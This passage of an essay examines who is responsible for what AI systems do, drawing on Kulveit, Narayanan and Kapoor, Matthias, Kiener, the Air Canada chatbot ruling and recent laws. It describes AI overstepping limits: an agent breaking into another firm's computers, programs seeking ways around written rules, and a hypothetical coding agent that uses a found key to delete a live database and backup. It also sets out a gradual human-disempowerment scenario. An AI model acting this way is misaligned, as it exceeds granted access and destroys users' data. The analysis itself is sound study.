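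Kulveit and colleagues therefore agree with the defenders that being needed gives people influence, but they add that this influence shrinks as the need shrinks. Their argument doesn't require an AI system to have agency or to disobey. Each system could do exactly what its owner asked while the owners handed over one decision after another, because a firm that insisted on checking everything would lose business to one that did not.

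They also doubt that one institution can easily rescue another. If people lose their wages, the state could tax AI companies and pay everybody an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for their living, while the state would no longer depend on their taxes, so it would gain power over them.

The rentier states are good evidence for only part of this. They suggest that most citizens lose influence when a government does not need their money, but humans still run these states. For humanity to lose control, the rulers and owners would also have to hand over their own decisions to AI systems. Kulveit and colleagues expect this because AI systems would work too fast, and on too large a scale, for people to oversee them. That prediction may not hold where mistakes have serious consequences.

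*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) objects that such scenarios assume uninterrupted technological progress. The objection has some force, because AI depends on the same economies and states that are supposed to decay. If they became too disordered to run chip factories and power grids, the replacement of people would slow down as well. That would be little comfort, since people would be keeping control through the breakdown of their own societies.

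The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) expect something much less dramatic. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed a great deal but remained technologies that people used. They see AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they think this will not require drastic policies or technical breakthroughs. They expect people to remain necessary because a growing part of human work will be controlling AI systems.

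Their case depends partly on AI's effects arriving slowly. In slides for the World Bank, also titled *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan says that the transformative effects will unfold "over decades", which would leave institutions time to adapt. The case also depends on a claim about power. The Berkman Klein Center's *Meta on Trial + Is A.I. a 'Normal' Technology?* (2025) quotes him as saying that power belongs to an AI system together with the environment in which people deploy it, and that this environment "is something that we control". This resembles Johnson and Verdicchio's distinction between a program and a system, but Narayanan attributes the control to people's decisions about what to connect and permit, not to the machine's need for electricity.

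The disagreement with Kulveit and colleagues is largely about whether "we" can act together. A hospital can require a doctor to approve every prescription. But when a rival offers cheaper treatment without this rule, whether other hospitals can keep it depends on regulators, insurers and patients. If the unsupervised system makes costly mistakes, competition may favour the hospitals that keep the rule, as Narayanan and Kapoor would hope. If it makes fewer mistakes than doctors do, competition will favour the rival, and the doctor's approval may become a formality.

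The two sides also consider different periods. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor reject the idea of a sudden take-off in AI and see no use in picturing the world beyond the scenario they describe. The worst outcomes in *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Kulveit and colleagues, may lie beyond that scenario. In their simplified model, wages rise at first, because AI makes the remaining human work more valuable, and then collapse before automation is complete. Rising wages over the next few years would therefore fit both views. Two of the measures that Kulveit and colleagues propose would be more informative: the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems make, and the amount of money they spend without supervision.

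## Who answers for what an AI system does?

Johnson and Ronacher both fear that calling AI an agent would excuse the people behind it. If the ticket program "decided" to refuse a refund, the company could blame the program. But the program has no money to pay and no reputation to lose, so the customer would have nobody to complain to.

But calling AI a tool can excuse its makers too. When one man stabs another, the police look for the attacker, not the person who made the knife. If an AI agent is a tool in the same sense, the firm that trained the model and the firm that sold it can both say that a customer misused a good product. So neither word settles who should answer for the harm, and we need an account of what makes somebody responsible.

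### Responsibility as a way to change conduct

Johnson and Verdicchio give two reasons for holding only people responsible. The first is that only people have intentions, which rests on their unproven premise about computation. The second is that responsibility is "a mechanism for motivating people to behave in particular ways". Legislators write laws partly to shape behaviour, and Johnson and Verdicchio think moral responsibility works similarly, because people who believe they are responsible tend to behave more responsibly. They conclude that society should hold responsible those who can make harm less likely. In their hypothetical case where an AI designed Volkswagen's cheating software, they argue that blaming the AI would do no good.

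The second reason doesn't depend on the first, because it concerns only who would take more care if we held them responsible. A farmer who has to pay when her cows trample a neighbour's wheat will mend her fence, regardless of what goes on in the cows' minds.

For the same reason, the theory cannot exclude machines forever. If a program became more careful because it expected a penalty, there would be some reason to hold it responsible too. The company could try this now by writing penalties into the ticket program's instructions. But somebody at the company would have to write them and check that they worked, so there would still be a reason to hold the company responsible.

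A more serious objection is that a useful practice can be unfair. For example, a court might scare every software firm into being more careful by punishing an engineer who had done nothing wrong. Johnson and Verdicchio would presumably answer that only people who could have prevented the harm are responsible for it. But that doesn't tell us what to do when nobody could have prevented it.

### The responsibility gap

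Andreas Matthias raised this problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which starts from the principle that we can fairly hold someone responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between alternatives.

For ordinary machines, the operating manual divides responsibility between the operator and the manufacturer. It describes what the machine will do, which gives the operator control over it, so she is responsible for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. The same is true even of a candle, which comes with no written manual because everybody knows how to use one. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

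Sometimes nobody is responsible. Matthias imagines a technician on Earth who steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm. Her radio signals take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole. We would not blame her, and society bears the loss, as it often does through taxes or insurance.

Matthias argues that machines that learn will produce many more such cases. Suppose a lift in an office tower learns from traffic patterns and one day leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, so he misses a meeting, which costs a lot of money. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. The manufacturer also could not have removed all such errors in advance, because the lift learns by trial and error.

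Having a person check the machine's decisions often doesn't help. Another of Matthias's examples is a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images, for use in places that have no experienced pathologist. If a pathologist were available to check each diagnosis, the clinic would not need the program. Matthias also thinks that modern societies can't do without such machines. The result is a "responsibility gap", in which machines cause harm but nobody has enough control over them to deserve the blame. This argument depends only on how much control people have, so it applies whether or not the lift is really intelligent.

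But people can be responsible for a risk without being able to predict each accident. Suppose the ticket program handles 400 tickets in a night and gets each one wrong with a probability of 1 per cent, independently of the others. The company can't tell which customers will suffer, but the probability that at least one will is

1 − 0.99^400 ≈ 0.98.

The company is almost certain to harm somebody, and it controls whether to run the program and whether to have a clerk deal with complaints in the morning. Matthias replies that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. That is true, but we don't need a guarantee to hold somebody responsible for taking a risk. He accepts that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but he treats this as a separate point and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. The ticket company did have a safer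 option, since it could have kept using clerks.

His argument is stronger for kinds of harm that nobody expected. Most companies would expect a ticket program to make some wrong refunds, but before the attack on Hugging Face, few would have expected an AI agent to break into another firm's computers. Developers can hardly call another such attack unforeseeable now. This part of the gap shrinks as people learn what AI systems do, though new systems may widen it again.

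In 2023 Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling companies such as Google and Apple. In *From coder to creator* (2009), he also proposed five criteria for holding machines responsible in a purely legal sense.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) divide the problem into four gaps. There may be nobody to blame for a harm, nobody who can explain it to those who suffered it, nobody who answers to the public for it, or nobody who feels obliged to prevent it. Matthias wrote mainly about blame, and a society could close the other three gaps without closing that one.

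### Answering for harm without being at fault

Kiener (2024), in *AI and Responsibility*, argues that harm from AI leaves us with too many responsible people rather than too few. His model is the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a careful lorry driver who runs over a child through bad luck. It would be wrong to blame the driver. But we would be appalled if the child's parents asked him what had happened and he said that it had nothing to do with him.

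Kiener concludes that a person who caused a harm must answer for it if she had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind, even if she was not at fault. Her answer may be quite short, such as an account of the precautions she took and an acknowledgement of her part in what happened.

Kiener defends this with an idea from the legal philosopher John Gardner. If you fail to do something you had a reason to do, the reason doesn't disappear, and you should do the next best thing. A parent who couldn't take her children to the beach today should take them tomorrow, or at least apologise. Similarly, the lorry driver can no longer avoid hitting the child, but he can still treat the parents as people he owes an explanation.

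Kiener then imagines a self-driving car. Carol wrote software that speeds the car up when the road looks clear, but it sometimes mistakes a gap in the fog for a clear road. Dan, the owner, fitted tyres that save fuel but grip less well in the wet. One foggy day the car speeds up, skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone. Kiener holds that Carol, Dan and any tester or regulator who contributed must all answer for it. In his view, each person is no less responsible when more people share the responsibility.

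Other philosophers disagree. David Shoemaker, for instance, denies that the lorry driver is answerable, because the accident doesn't reflect his judgment. Even if Kiener is right, people who took proper care can avoid blame by showing that they did. Six people might each tell an injured passenger that they had done their best, leaving her with nobody to blame. Kiener accepts that dealing with so many answerable people is hard in practice, but his account gives the passenger the right to an explanation from each of them, even if nobody could have predicted the crash.

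### Employers and dog owners

None of these accounts requires AI systems to lack agency. Johnson and Verdicchio's second reason depends on who can prevent harm, Matthias's argument on who had control, and Kiener's on who caused the harm and should have guarded against it. We also often hold people responsible for the actions of other agents.

If a courier jumps a red light during a delivery and knocks over a cyclist, in many countries her employer has to pay, even if it trained her well and told her to obey the traffic lights. Lawyers call this vicarious liability. The employer can't avoid it by pointing out that the courier is an agent with intentions of her own, because it is liable for what she did wrong in the course of her work. Dog owners are in a similar position when their dogs bite someone.

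The comparison with employers is not exact, because vicarious liability normally requires the employee to have committed a legal wrong, and a program can't commit one because it is not a person in law. Chan and colleagues' example of negligent hiring avoids this difficulty, because the employer is liable for its own carelessness in choosing someone unsuitable. A company that let an untested program issue refunds would be careless in much the same way.

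In other cases, another person's agency does provide an excuse. Suppose a driving instructor teaches a young man to drive, and ten years later the man robs a bank and escapes by car. We don't hold the instructor responsible, because the man freely chose to rob the bank. If AI systems were agents like the robber, their developers might claim that, like the instructor, they aren't responsible for what those systems do.

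But the instructor has an excuse largely because the robber can answer for the robbery himself. A dog that runs out through an open gate also acts, but that does not excuse the owner who left the gate open. So a developer who wanted to use this excuse would have to show that its AI system is a *responsible* agent, one that we could fairly blame, and not just a functional agent like a dog. Even responsible agency might not be enough, since the courier is a responsible adult and her employer still has to pay.

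### Should we avoid the word "agent"?

One could accept all this and still think it unwise to speak of AI agency, because people will draw the wrong conclusion. Fritz, Brandt and colleagues, in *Moral agency without responsibility*, recommend keeping "agent" and "agency" for human beings. One of their examples is a program that Amazon built to rate job applicants. It marked down CVs that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club captain", and Amazon eventually abandoned it. When such a system harms someone, Fritz and colleagues count eight candidates for responsibility:

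- the AI system
- the users
- their managers
- the organisation
- the data scientists
- the people who supplied the training data
- the software engineers
- the developers of the underlying algorithm

Fritz and colleagues think that counting a machine's behaviour as moral agency makes it harder to decide who answers for what an AI system does. Floridi, for example, calls some programs moral agents but says that they are not responsible for anything. Fritz and colleagues reply that "moral agent" is an empty term if it carries no responsibility. An avalanche can also do great harm, and nobody calls it a moral agent. We can reprogram a faulty system or switch it off without calling it one either.

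They have a different complaint about Peter-Paul Verbeek, a philosopher of technology who holds that moral agency emerges only from people and technology together. They argue that if he is right, we can no longer attribute an action to any particular person. They think better of Johnson's triadic agency because it makes only people responsible, but they find it misleading that she uses one word for people, programs and combinations of the two. They would rather call the program a "factor" or a "cause".

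Their criticism of Floridi is convincing, because it is hard to see what "moral" adds once he has removed responsibility. But it doesn't apply to agency in general. Their list of harmful things that nobody would call moral includes both a rabid dog and an avalanche, and calling both of them "causes" hides the fact that only the dog acts. If a fence blocks its path, the dog may look for a way round, which an avalanche can't do.

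Chan and colleagues cite a survey about fictional AI robots in which respondents tended to hold the developers, not the robots, morally responsible. This is some evidence against the fear that people will blame AI systems instead of their developers. However, answers about fictional robots may not predict what people will say when a company is trying to avoid paying them.

Chan and colleagues attribute agency to AI systems but responsibility to people. They compare AI systems to the "agents" of economics and people to the "principals". A principal, such as a shop owner, delegates a task to an agent, such as a manager, who knows things the owner doesn't and may have different incentives. Economists study this relationship partly to find out what the owner should check.

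In the same way, knowing about a program's agency can help us hold people to account, because it affects which precautions we can expect of them. A company that believes its ticket program can only follow instructions may think a written rule against large refunds is enough. If tests show that the program looks for ways around such rules, the company needs a limit the program can't change. A company that has seen those tests and still relies on the written rule has a much weaker excuse when something goes wrong.

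### How the law has dealt with it

British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal made an early ruling on this question in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt used Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot said that travellers could claim a reduced bereavement fare up to 90 days after the airline issued the ticket, even if they had already flown, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Air Canada refused the refund, although one of its employees admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

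According to the ruling, Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its "agents, servants, or representatives", including a chatbot, and did not explain why. The tribunal took this to mean, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The case is famous for the "separate legal entity" claim, but that wording is the tribunal's, not the airline's. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay 812.02 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

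The tribunal also said that the chatbot was "just a part of Air Canada's website", which sounds like the argument that AI systems lack agency of their own because they are parts of a larger system. But the airline would presumably have been just as liable if a clerk, who is an agent, had given the same advice by telephone. The tribunal reached its decision without information about what kind of chatbot it was, since Air Canada provided none.

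California has since passed a law, AB 316, that bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by saying that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The law doesn't deny that AI systems can act autonomously. Defendants can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable or that somebody else was at fault, so some of Matthias's problem remains.

The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system partly as a machine-based system designed to operate with "varying levels of autonomy", and it places duties on the companies that provide and deploy such systems. A company therefore can't escape the Act by showing that its system works autonomously, since autonomy helps to bring the system under the Act.

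Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, propose that courts sometimes treat what an AI system does as intentional. They argue that intent in law has never been only a matter of someone's state of mind, because courts infer it from conduct, or attribute it to companies, in order to allocate blame and manage risk. On their view, a court could do this with an AI system's conduct for a particular legal purpose and attribute that conduct to the people or companies behind the system, without making the system a legal person.

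This also makes people responsible, but for almost the opposite of Johnson and Verdicchio's first reason, which is that machines have no intentions. A rule that makes owners responsible is of little use to a victim who cannot identify the owner, as Hugging Face at first could not.

### A deleted database

Ronacher wrote that if your tool deletes your database, you are at fault. Suppose a small bicycle rental firm uses an AI agent to write code. A programmer there asks it to fix a problem in a test copy of the booking system. The agent's password doesn't work, so it searches the firm's files, finds a key that somebody left in an old document, and uses it to delete what it takes to be a damaged test database. But the key belongs to the live system, and the agent deletes all the bookings along with the only backup, which the firm kept in the same place.

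At least three parties had some control over what happened.

| | What it controlled | What it could have foreseen |
|---|---|---|
| **User: the bicycle firm** | Where it kept its keys and backups | An agent that can read the files may find a key in them |
| **Deployer: the company that sells the coding tool** | Which commands the tool runs without asking | Some customers will leave keys lying around |
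| **Developer: the company that trained the model** | Training, testing and warnings | The model may look for another way in when a password fails |

Ronacher is right that the firm was careless with its key. But if we blame only the firm, the company that let its tool delete a database without asking anyone has nothing to answer for. On Kiener's view, all three must explain themselves if each contributed to the loss and had a duty to guard against it.

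In Johnson and Verdicchio's theory, it also matters who could most easily have prevented the harm. Suppose the coding tool has 10,000 customers, and each year one in a thousand loses a database worth 100,000 dollars, for a total loss of a million dollars a year. The seller could prevent nearly all of this by requiring a person to confirm every deletion, at a cost of 50,000 dollars a year. The customers could prevent the same losses by keeping separate backups, but this would cost 60 dollars each, or 600,000 dollars in total. That is a good reason to put pressure on the seller first. But if the seller had to cover every loss in full, customers would have less reason to keep backups, which also protect them against fire and theft.

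We can work out who answers for what the coding agent did without deciding whether it acted or merely malfunctioned. The distinction matters more for the precautions the firm takes before the programmer goes home. If the agent were like a backup script, she could read its commands, see that none of them touched the live system, and leave it to run. But the agent may look for another way in when its password fails, so she also has to make sure it can't find a working key.
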